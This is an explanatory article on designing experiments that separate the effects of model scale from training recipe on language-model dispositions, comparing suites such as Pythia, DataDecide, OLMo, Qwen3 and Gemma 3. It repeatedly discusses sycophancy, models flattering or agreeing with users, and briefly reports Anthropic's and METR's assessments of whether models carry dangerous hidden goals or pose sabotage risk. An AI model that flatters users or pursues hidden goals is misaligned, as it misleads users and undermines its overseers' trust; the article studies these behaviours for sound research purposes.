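# Experimental designs for separating the effects of model scale from those of the training recipe

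## What model scale and training recipe are, and why comparisons confuse them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on examples. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the model's output closer to a target. A model's scale is measured by its number of parameters, or by the amount of text or computation used to train it. The training recipe is everything else the developer chooses, including which text to train on and which outputs to reward late in training.

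Scale and recipe usually change together. A company releasing a new model has often made it larger or trained it for longer, and has also replaced data and reworked the later stages of training. If the new model flatters its users more than the old one did, comparing the two models can't show whether the change in scale or the change in recipe is responsible. To find out, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

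### The stages of training

Most current models go through the same broad training sequence. The Olmo 3 family is a good example because the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the web. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage and the larger one on 5.5 trillion. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has had little training in answering people.

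Midtraining continues training on a smaller, selected set of data. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The team also mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A habit seen in the finished assistant may therefore have started before the model was trained to be an assistant. The team then trained the smaller model on another 50 billion tokens, and the larger on another 100 billion, to extend the length of text each can handle.

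Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It commonly has three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses.
- Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit a separate reward model to such judgements and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the Olmo team used, skips the reward model and shifts the language model straight towards the preferred responses.
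- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. It is the usual way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

All the base training for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, including several runs of each step with different settings. This shorter time is one reason to expect post-training to change from release to release.

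The institute also made several finished models from each base model, including one that writes out its reasoning before it answers and one that answers directly. A base model and the later versions trained from its weights form a lineage, and the copies of the weights saved during training are checkpoints. Researchers call Olmo 3 fully open because it comes with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. An open-weight model comes with only its final weights, and many commercial developers release neither weights nor recipe.

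### Scale, recipe and disposition

Scale is commonly measured by parameters, training tokens or compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), and these measures can rank two models differently. The larger Olmo 3 model has more than four times the parameters of the smaller one but saw slightly fewer tokens in pretraining. Its training still used much more compute, since compute rises roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens. Anyone who says that a behaviour "grows with scale" therefore has to say which measure they mean.

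The recipe covers the data and its order, the architecture (the internal layout of the network), the settings of the training algorithm, and the stages and rewards of post-training. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, draw the line in much the same place. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error at guessing text from its parameters N and its training tokens D. One standard version is

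L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

where L is the error and N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. Researchers normally hold the architecture and the data fixed while they fit the law. So the recipe has not gone away. It sits inside the constants, and a different recipe can give different ones.

To see how much the recipe adds, Liu and colleagues tried to predict the scores of 92 open base models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. Adding details of architecture and data to parameter and token counts improved the predictions by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. This is decent evidence that scale alone doesn't fully predict benchmark scores, but it is correlational. The sample also excluded models with post-training, the first place to look for the origin of flattery or refusal.

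Those benchmarks mostly measure capability, which is what a model is able to do. A disposition, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is what a model tends to do in a certain kind of situation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns staff to tasks, which might be able to find the best allocation and still favour one age group. The paper also lists sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, as a disposition.

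More capability generally means more success, whereas too much or too little of a disposition can do harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious.

Differences in capability can also be mistaken for differences in disposition, especially in experiments on model size. A small model cannot flatter a user's belief if it cannot work out what that belief is. A larger model may flatter the user often because it understands the question, even if its tendency to please is no stronger. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues dealt with this by writing questions so easy that ability should hardly affect the answer. Any comparison of small and large models needs a similar safeguard.

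### Why the source of a disposition matters

If a bad disposition grows with model size while the recipe stays the same, a developer who uses that recipe to train a larger model should expect a stronger disposition. If the disposition comes from the recipe, the developer can change the recipe, perhaps with a few days of post-training.

There is no general rule for which case applies. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published trends that go in different directions. Several studies report more sycophancy in larger models, while another reports that RLHF models become harder to provoke into harmful answers as they grow. Even closely related tendencies can change in opposite directions with scale. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied how readily models repeat material from their context. In both families tested, larger models were better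 at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares safety scores across many models, attributes more influence to the choice of post-training than to size.

Most of the comparisons in Canale's collection involve only two to five sizes from one model family. Canale measures how fast the effort needed to control a given risk rises with a model's size or capability. He treats that rate as specific to the combination of risk, training method and test, so a trend with size measured under one training method may differ under another.

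This becomes pressing when a developer has to argue that a model is safe to use. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, but that gets harder as models improve. The other option is to argue that the model isn't disposed to do serious harm, and the evidence for this is often about training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out an argument in which high performance during training implies that the model is approximately aligned, meaning that it aims at what its developers intend. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests that developers could predict how a model will behave in use from patterns in similarly trained models. If the evidence comes from smaller models, such arguments also depend on the training working as well on the larger one.

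Anthropic faced this problem in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April 2026 to a limited set of customers. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no dangerous hidden goals, partly because earlier models had come out of a broadly similar process and wide use of them had turned up no sign of such goals. It gave this "continuity argument" less weight than before because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than earlier jumps.

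Anthropic was even more doubtful about its own experiments. Its researchers had tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, and small changes to the normal training had not readily produced subtle or coherent misalignment. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview's much greater capability "significantly limits our confidence that these findings will generalize". Anthropic later warns in the same document that alignment is so sensitive to the details of fine-tuning that the evidence does not automatically carry over even to similar models. Its reservation about the Sonnet 4 results concerns capability, not strictly size, and better training can also raise capability. The caution is still warranted, because a finding about how training affects one model is weaker evidence about how the same training affects a much more capable one.

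METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had raised a similar doubt a month earlier. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had argued that the changes in "scale and training" since Opus 4.5 were unlikely to have altered the model's alignment dramatically. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) answers that the changes were plausibly large enough to rule out strong assurance from the older model's behaviour. METR, which had seen unpublished details of the changes, rated this a minor issue and agreed that models trained by Anthropic's current practices were relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. But both sides treat scale and training together, and the right response depends on which of them is the concern. Tests on small models under the new recipe might catch a problem caused by the recipe early, but they offer limited comfort about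 one caused by size.

### An invented example

Let Y(s, r, u) be the measured behaviour of a model as a function of its scale s, its training recipe r and chance u. Y could be, for instance, the percentage of test questions on which the model gives in to a user's wrong opinion. Chance includes the random starting weights and the order of the data, both of which a number called the seed fixes, and the randomness in the model's answers. The test stays the same throughout.

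The next example uses two model sizes and two training recipes. The figures are invented, and each is an average over enough repeated runs that random variation is negligible.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 20% |
| Large model | 20% | 50% |

A developer sells small-A, then replaces it with large-B. Users see the behaviour go from 10% to 50%, a rise of 40 percentage points. With all four cells in view, the rise comes apart as follows:

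- Scale alone adds 10 points (from small-A to large-A).
- The recipe alone adds 10 points (from small-A to small-B).
- The remaining 20 points appear only when the large size and recipe B occur together.

Those last 20 points are the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one cause changes with the level of the other. It equals large-B minus large-A minus small-B plus small-A, or 50 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 20.

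Users have only a small model trained with recipe A and a large model trained with recipe B, so scale and recipe vary together. Statisticians call this confounding. Comparing the two models can't show whether scale, recipe, or both caused the difference in their results.

| Small-B | Large-A | Scale alone | Recipe alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
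| 50% | 10% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 40 |

More test questions would not help, since even perfect measurements of small-A and large-B fit every row. Only the missing cells can settle it.

When scale and recipe interact, the effect of the recipe depends on the size of the model. In the original example, moving from recipe A to B adds 10 points to the small model and 30 to the large one. A developer who has large-B and is considering a return to recipe A needs the second number, because the change would reduce the behaviour from 50% to 20%. Someone who had tested the two recipes only on small models would have expected a drop of 10 points and might not have made the change.

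The size of an interaction also depends on the units. In percentage points, half of the rise is interaction. In ratios, scale alone doubles the behaviour, and so does the recipe alone. Without interaction, the two together would therefore give 40%, and the observed 50% is only a quarter above that. Both measures are valid, but experimenters should say which one they are using when they claim an interaction.

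Even the full table shows only the joint effect of everything that differs between recipes A and B, which may include the data, the reward model and a dozen settings. If each cell came from a single training run, some of the differences between cells could also be due to chance.

Each of the main designs adds evidence that a comparison of small-A with large-B lacks. A model suite, which is a set of models of several sizes trained by one documented recipe, adds large-A. An experiment that crosses size with a training change also adds small-B, which makes it possible to measure the interaction. Checkpoints from a single model show at which stage of training a behaviour appeared, and ablations, which change one ingredient and keep the rest, show which part of the recipe produced it. Repeated runs with new seeds measure how much results vary by chance. With closed models, an outsider usually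 cannot add large-A or small-B, and has to work out how many rows of the table above the public evidence can exclude.

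## Deciding what to hold fixed when model size changes

Filling the large-A cell requires training a large model with the small model's recipe. Some parts of the recipe carry over easily, such as the sources of the text and the general architecture, but some of its numbers can't all stay the same when model size changes. A developer who makes a model ten times larger can keep the number of training tokens fixed, which leaves a tenth as much text per parameter. The developer can instead use ten times as many tokens, which keeps the text per parameter fixed but trains the large model on more text than the small one. Both count as "the same recipe at another size", and they can give different answers about the effect of size.

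### How long to train each size

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. The number of training tokens per parameter therefore falls from about 4,300 at 70 million parameters to 25 at 12 billion.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the 12-billion-parameter model with one of 1.4 billion. The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens. The smaller model could then match the larger in any of these ways:

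| Match on | Tokens for the 1.4B model | Tokens per parameter | Compute, as a share of the 12B model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 214 | 12% |
| Tokens per parameter | 35 billion | 25 | 1.4% |
| Compute | 2,570 billion | 1,836 | 100% |

The longest of these runs uses more than seventy times as much text as the shortest.

Training every model on the same number of tokens suits questions about exposure. If models pick up flattery from certain web pages, for example, the Pythia suite is useful because all its models were trained on the same pages at the same point in training. But the smaller models see far more tokens per parameter, so a trend across the suite reflects both the number of parameters and how thoroughly each model has been trained for its size.

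An equal ratio of training tokens to parameters removes that difference. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) held it at about 100 in *DataDecide* for 14 model sizes, up to roughly a billion parameters. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) offers some evidence that the ratio is sensible to match. It reports that rescaled loss curves lined up for models from about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters when the models shared the ratio, the learning-rate schedule and a timescale set by the optimiser. But matching the ratio means training larger models on more text, so compute rises with the square of the parameter count. In *DataDecide*, the largest models trained on 250 times as many tokens as the smallest.

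The ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on whether one counts the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). Without embeddings, Magnusson and colleagues' "1B" model has 1.18 billion parameters and a ratio closer to 85, while Pythia's smallest model has only 19 million parameters and a ratio of almost 16,000.

Equal compute suits a developer with a fixed compute budget who is choosing between a larger model and a longer training run. It doesn't isolate size well, because larger models have to train on less text. It can also change the data, since smaller models may have to repeat text. Pythia's text collection holds 334 billion tokens, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the table would have to go through it almost eight times.

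A researcher can also match models on what they have learned by comparing them at equal loss or capability. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plotted accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests against loss on the correct answers. For each test, models from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters tended to fall on one curve, whether or not they had finished training, so models with the same loss had about the same accuracy regardless of size.

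Matching models on capability is attractive for studying dispositions because it holds ability roughly constant. But if larger models flatter more because they understand people better, matching removes that part of the effect. The researcher would find that size hardly matters, and the result could falsely reassure a developer about to train a larger and more capable model.

Equal loss may also be out of reach. Bhagia and colleagues model the loss as

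L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to training runs. More tokens shrink only the middle term, so a small model can't get below A/N^α + E however long it trains. If the large model is already below that level, the only match left is an earlier, half-trained version of it.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint spoils the match

Biderman and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model reaches 35 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter, near step 17,000. Comparing that checkpoint with the finished 12-billion-parameter model, which has the same ratio, would be convenient because retraining takes a lot of compute.

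The trouble is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it over the rest of the run. Pythia's rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak. Ignoring the warmup, the fraction of the peak at step t of T is

0.1 + 0.45 × [1 + cos(πt/T)]

At step 17,000 of 143,000, the small model's learning rate is still 97% of its peak, while the finished large model's has fallen to a tenth of its peak. Large updates speed up early training but keep the parameters fluctuating, and the loss falls further when smaller updates at the end let them settle. The small model's checkpoint is therefore probably worse than a model of the same size whose schedule was built for 35 billion tokens, and anyone comparing it with the large model would mistake that deficit for an effect of size.

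No choice of Pythia checkpoints can match models of different sizes on both tokens per parameter and position in the training schedule, because all the sizes share one schedule.

In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) compared 4,842 learning-rate schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one.

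In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) gathered data on 485 models and found that including intermediate checkpoints when fitting scaling laws greatly improved predictions of a larger model's loss. They accept that partly trained models and models fully trained on less data "generally differ", but the difference was small enough for this purpose. Because this evidence concerns loss curves fitted to many checkpoints, it doesn't show that a disposition measured at one intermediate checkpoint matches that of a finished model.

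Choshen and colleagues recommend discarding loss measurements from the first 10 billion tokens of training, where the loss is erratic. Pythia's smallest model reaches a ratio of 25 tokens per parameter after only 1.75 billion tokens, so comparing models at that ratio would rely on a measurement from this early period.

The clean solution is to retrain the small model with a learning rate schedule of the right length. An alternative that takes less compute is to resume from a somewhat earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate quickly. Bhagia and colleagues did something similar with a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens on a schedule meant for 5 trillion. They trained it on 50 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate linearly to 10% of its peak.

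### Identical settings or tuned settings

The learning rate is a second problem, because its best value changes with model size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this in simple image classifiers with layers from 256 to 8,192 units wide. Under standard settings, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very poorly or failed to train. Using the same learning rate at every size can therefore train one size well and another badly.

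Pythia and DataDecide both use lower learning rates for larger models. Pythia's peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the two largest, while its batch size (the amount of text used for each update) stays constant. DataDecide's rate falls from 0.014 to 0.0021, and its batch size grows from 32 sequences of text to 704. Magnusson and colleagues say they chose DataDecide's settings for each size so that poor settings wouldn't confound the comparison.

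Using identical settings at every model size does have advantages. They are easy to report, and they prevent a researcher from searching harder for good settings at one size than at another. Tuning in this literature also almost always aims to minimize loss, and a learning rate that is best for predicting text may still affect flattery or refusal. On balance, tuning at each size is still the better default, because a badly trained large model is weak evidence about large models. The researcher then keeps the rule for choosing the settings fixed across sizes.

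### Rules for carrying settings between sizes

Searching for the best settings at full size is often too expensive, so developers search on a small model and convert the settings they find to the larger size. The best-known method is maximal update parametrisation, or muP, which *Tensor Programs V* turned into a practical procedure.

muP is based on how sums of random numbers grow. The sum of n independent random numbers with mean zero typically has a size of about √n. Dividing the sum by √n keeps its size steady as n grows, so a multiplier that works well for a hundred numbers also works for ten thousand. A neural network layer also adds up many terms, and its width determines how many. Under standard settings, a single training step can make the output grow with the width. muP counters this by rescaling the starting weights and learning rates layer by layer. With the Adam optimiser, for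 example, the learning rate of the hidden layers is inversely proportional to their width. Each layer then changes by a similar amount per step in narrow and wide models, so one master learning rate suits both.

*Tensor Programs V* used this method to tune a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

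The theory covers only width, but in practice larger models are also deeper and train for longer. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a muP learning rate transferred well to wider image models but left a much deeper one undertrained. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that muP alone doesn't cover batch size or training length either. In their experiments, the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of steps. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes a cube root instead. For a run eight times as long, the square root means cutting the rate by 65% and the cube root by half. This matters for any suite with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, because its larger models train for longer.

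Some researchers instead fit a formula for the best learning rate to small runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. In its formula, the best rate is proportional to N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35), where N is model size and D is the amount of training data. On models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the formula gave better test scores than an extended version of muP. Batch size is even less settled. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) notes that earlier work gives contradictory rules, and its method chooses batch size to suit the hardware and converts only the learning rate.

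The OLMo model ladder, from the developers of Olmo 3, provides such rules for a set of models. Bhagia and colleagues used it to train models of four sizes for four lengths each, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. From the smallest size to the largest, the peak learning rate falls from 0.00097 to 0.00052 and the batch size triples. The warmup lasts for about as many tokens as the model has parameters, and the learning-rate decay is set to match the length of each run. Because each size is trained for each length, a researcher can estimate the effects of size and training length separately, which the finished models of Pythia and DataDecide do not allow.

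These rules are for pretraining. *Tensor Programs V* warns that muP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, so a researcher who applies the same post-training to several model sizes has less guidance on the learning rate and should try more than one at each size.

### How training settings distorted a law of scale

A dispute over scaling laws shows how much such settings can matter. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size for a given amount of compute C grows as C^0.88. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5. Under the first law, a hundred times the compute calls for a model about 58 times larger, trained on less than twice as many tokens. Under the second, it calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team used their law to build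 Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the source of the disagreement in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by starting close to Kaplan's set-up and changing one thing after another. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two web-text datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
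|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay; tune batch size, learning rate and one Adam setting by size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the layer that produces the model's predictions, which Kaplan's team had left out. That layer accounts for a small share of the total compute in a large model but most of it in a tiny one.

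"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size. At small compute budgets, training could end before warmup did. This favored smaller models, which could train on more tokens and get past warmup within the same budget. The best model size therefore looked too small at small budgets, which made it seem to grow too steeply as budgets increased.

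That left a gap between exponents of 0.60 and 0.50. Hoffmann's team had suspected that the learning-rate decay was responsible, but fitting it to each run moved the exponent only to 0.57. Porian and colleagues closed the gap by tuning the optimiser settings for each model size, even though they had gone back to a constant learning rate. The main cause was batch size. Kaplan's batch of about 524,000 tokens gave small models only a few hundred updates at these budgets, which was probably too few.

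The supposed scaling law was therefore partly an effect of training settings, which distorted the results because they stayed the same at every model size. Porian and colleagues expect these particular distortions to fade in larger models, but that is little help to academic researchers, who mostly work with small ones.

Pythia's batch is four times the size of Kaplan's. The larger batch seems harmless in the finished models, which all had 143,000 updates. Biderman and colleagues found that they performed about as well as other models of their size. But at 25 tokens per parameter, the smallest Pythia model has had only about 830 updates. Comparing that checkpoint with the largest model at the same ratio would bring back Kaplan's problem, and the small model's learning-rate schedule would also be unfinished.

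### A fixed recipe at child scale

A similar problem arose in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, October 2026), a study of models trained on roughly the language of a child's surroundings. The data were transcripts of home recordings and synthetic dialogue written for a two-year-old. Feng and Frank trained models of 14 million and 92 million parameters and mainly varied the amount of data, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words in the main series. Every model went through its data 20 times with the same settings, which they call "fixed-recipe scaling".

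They then tried seven other configurations on part of this range. The original recipe was not the best in any of the 20 combinations of data source, data size and model size. A recipe with stronger safeguards against memorising the data and twice as many passes over it was best in 14.

Tuning changed one of the findings. Feng and Frank had asked how much data a neural model needs to predict speech better than a simple program that counts short word sequences. For the home recordings, the neural model needed between 800,000 and 1.6 million words under the fixed recipe, and between 400,000 and 800,000 with tuning. Tuning reduced the amount of data needed in three of the four comparisons.

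Since one alternative won most of the time, much of the trouble may have come from a poor choice of recipe rather than a need for different settings at each size. A researcher can't tell which without trying alternatives at both the smallest and largest sizes, and any claim about size should include this check. Feng and Frank did this and reported that the crossover depends on training choices.

### Matching the design to the question

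| Question | Hold fixed | What still changes with size |
|---|---|---|
| Do larger models behave differently after seeing the same text? | Tokens, data and data order | Compute rises; tokens per parameter fall |
| Do larger models behave differently when each trains equally long for its size? | Tokens per parameter, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each run | Tokens and compute rise |
| With a fixed budget, would a larger model behave differently from a smaller one trained for longer? | Compute | Tokens fall |
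| Does size matter apart from what the model can do? | Loss, or the score on a relevant capability test | Training length; any effect that works through capability disappears |
| What will happen if a developer scales up its usual recipe? | The developer's rules for choosing data, training length and settings | Whatever those rules change, including learning rate and batch size |
| Does longer training change behaviour at one size? | Parameters and data sources, with a complete schedule for each length | Size stays the same; tokens, ratio and compute rise together |

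## Choosing a suite of models that share a recipe

Training one recipe at several sizes takes a lot of compute, so most researchers who need the large-A cell look for a suite that someone else has already trained. All the available suites leave something out, and some popular groups of models look like suites but mix several recipes.

### Suites built for research

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia to study how language models change with training and size, and Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to compare pretraining datasets. More recently, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues introduced OlmPool, a suite that varies the architecture, in *Cracks in the Foundation*. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the Chinese-Pythia suite for *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* and promise to release it when the paper is published.

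| Suite | Fixed | Varies | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Tokens, data order, batch size | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters; 2 versions of the data | Post-training, recent data |
| DataDecide | Tokens per parameter, rule for choosing settings | 25 datasets; 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion parameters; 3 seeds | Post-training, larger models |
| OlmPool | Data and their order, tokenizer, learning rate | 4 architectural choices across 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Post-training, other sizes |
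| Chinese-Pythia | Tokens, data, tokenizer | 5 sizes, 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Post-training, larger models |

Pythia has the most detailed record of training. Each of its 16 models (eight sizes trained on each version of the data) comes with 154 checkpoints, including ten from the first 512 steps. The suite also includes a tool that shows which text a model saw at each step.

Biderman and colleagues used the checkpoints to study how accuracy depends on the pretraining text. After step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters started to do better on questions whose key terms were more common in that text. The smaller models mostly didn't show this pattern. A researcher with only finished models, or models of only one size, would have missed part of this result.

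Pythia uses the same design choices at every size, even where they were expected to hurt the small models. But depth doesn't increase steadily with size. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, the 1-billion model has 16 wider ones, and the 1.4-billion model has 24 again. If a behaviour depends on depth, the 1-billion model may depart from the trend across the other sizes.

The second version of Pythia's data leaves out near-duplicate documents, which shrinks it to 207 billion tokens. Models trained on it start a second pass near step 98,700, while models trained on the original never finish their first. A difference between the finished models could come from removing duplicates or from repeating data. Comparing checkpoints from the same step, before the second pass starts, avoids this problem and keeps both models at the same point in the learning-rate schedule.

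DataDecide is the better choice for questions about data. Its 1,050 models include some trained on Dolma, a large open text collection, and others trained on Dolma without code, without Reddit or without Flan, a set of tasks written as instructions. A researcher could use them to test whether Reddit posts make a base model more likely to agree with a false claim, and whether the effect changes with model size. The three seeds are of limited use here because only the largest size has three finished runs. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stop after 25% of the target compute budget.

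OlmPool's models are all one size, but they show how many separate design choices the word "architecture" can cover. Bertsch and colleagues varied four choices taken from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families: how the network rescales its internal signals, whether parts of its attention mechanism share stored information, whether some layers attend only to nearby text, and how long the pretraining texts are. They trained each model on 140 billion tokens and then on 10 billion tokens of long documents.

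The models scored almost the same on ordinary tests before training on long documents. Afterwards, their scores on a test of long-text ability ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Restricting some layers to nearby text lowered the score by about 1 point in a model without shared attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it, so these two parts of the recipe interact. Matching models on capability is therefore risky, since two models with equal scores on short tests may still differ greatly in a long conversation.

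### How far OLMo counts as one recipe

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI fill the biggest gap in these suites by including post-trained versions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute later added one with 1 billion. Ettinger and colleagues give the details for Olmo 3.

| | OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
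| Pretraining | One published data mix | 5.9 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens from the same mix |
| Midtraining | One published data mix | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged |
| Long-text training | None | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Data for post-training direct-answer models | Separate SFT and DPO data for each size; one RLVR set | One set for each step | The same sets |
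| Data for post-training reasoning models | No such models | Its own SFT, DPO and RLVR sets | Its own SFT, DPO and RLVR sets |

The OLMo 2 base models were trained with nearly the same recipe at several sizes. Their post-training follows one procedure but uses different examples for each size, so a small difference in how much the 7B and 32B assistants flatter users might come from those examples. With three sizes, a researcher can at least see whether flattery changes steadily with size.

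The 1B model extends the range of sizes, but its training path differs from the others. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists an extra RLVR checkpoint for it between DPO and the final version. Researchers who include it can compare all four sizes at the DPO checkpoint, before the paths split.

Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes. The 7B model was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter and the 32B on about 170, so the pair is better for comparing models trained on the same text than for comparing models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

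The direct-answer versions of Olmo 3 are the best pair for studying dispositions. Both sizes went through SFT, DPO and RLVR with the same published datasets, and checkpoints are available after each step. The reasoning versions are a poor pair because the two sizes were trained on different data. The flagship, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is an even worse match for the 7B reasoning model than the original 32B version is, because it also had a longer round of reinforcement learning.

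Models trained on the same data can still differ in settings such as learning rate and batch size. The institute published the training code and logs for both generations, and a researcher should use them to compare these settings before attributing a difference to size.

*Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) extends this openness to models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It includes a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, but lists a DPO checkpoint only for the 8B model, so comparing the SFT checkpoints across sizes is safer than comparing the finished models.

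### Why open-weight families may only look like suites

Most studies of dispositions instead use open-weight families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. These models are capable and come in many sizes, and they are named as if only the size changes within a family. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), for example, lists all three families by size under the heading "Model Suite".

But their developers want each model to be as good as possible for its size, and they can improve a small model with little compute by using a larger one. In distillation, the small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), often including the teacher's probability for each possible next token. In pruning, developers remove parts of a trained network and then train what is left to recover its performance.

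Either method can bias a comparison of sizes. If the teacher's answers flatter users, the student may learn to flatter them too, and the family would then show little effect of size even if models trained separately would have differed a lot. The comparison can also overstate the effect of size, because a student may copy its teacher's style but not all of its judgement.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, that look much like a suite until their recipes split after pretraining. All eight trained on about 36 trillion tokens in the same three pretraining stages, and the team predicted the best learning rate and batch size for each model.

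Post-training is different. The 32B and 235B models go through four steps:

1. SFT on long worked solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. More SFT, to combine reasoning with direct answers.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, partly with a reward model trained on human preferences.

The other six models skip these four steps. They first train on responses from larger models, then generate their own responses while training moves their token probabilities towards those of the 32B or 235B model. According to the Qwen team, this takes a tenth of the GPU hours that the four steps take and works better for small models.

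Comparing the 14B and 32B assistants may therefore mean comparing a student with its own teacher. Only the 32B model was trained directly on the human-preference reward, a plausible source of flattery. Comparing base models would avoid this problem, but Ettinger and colleagues note that the Qwen team did not release the 32B base model. The best size comparison available within Qwen3 is therefore among the smaller base models. The team kept the same training approach for its later models that also handle images (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

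Google DeepMind distilled every size of Gemma 3, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In pretraining, each model learned from a teacher model's probabilities for 256 sampled tokens at each position. The report describes one post-training approach for the whole family, which combined distillation from a large assistant model with reinforcement learning.

The four models differ in more than size. The 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion, which is about 2,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 520 for the largest. The 1B model also can't process images, and its context window is a quarter as long as the others'. The 4B and 12B models are the best-matched pair, with about 1,000 tokens per parameter each and the same image component.

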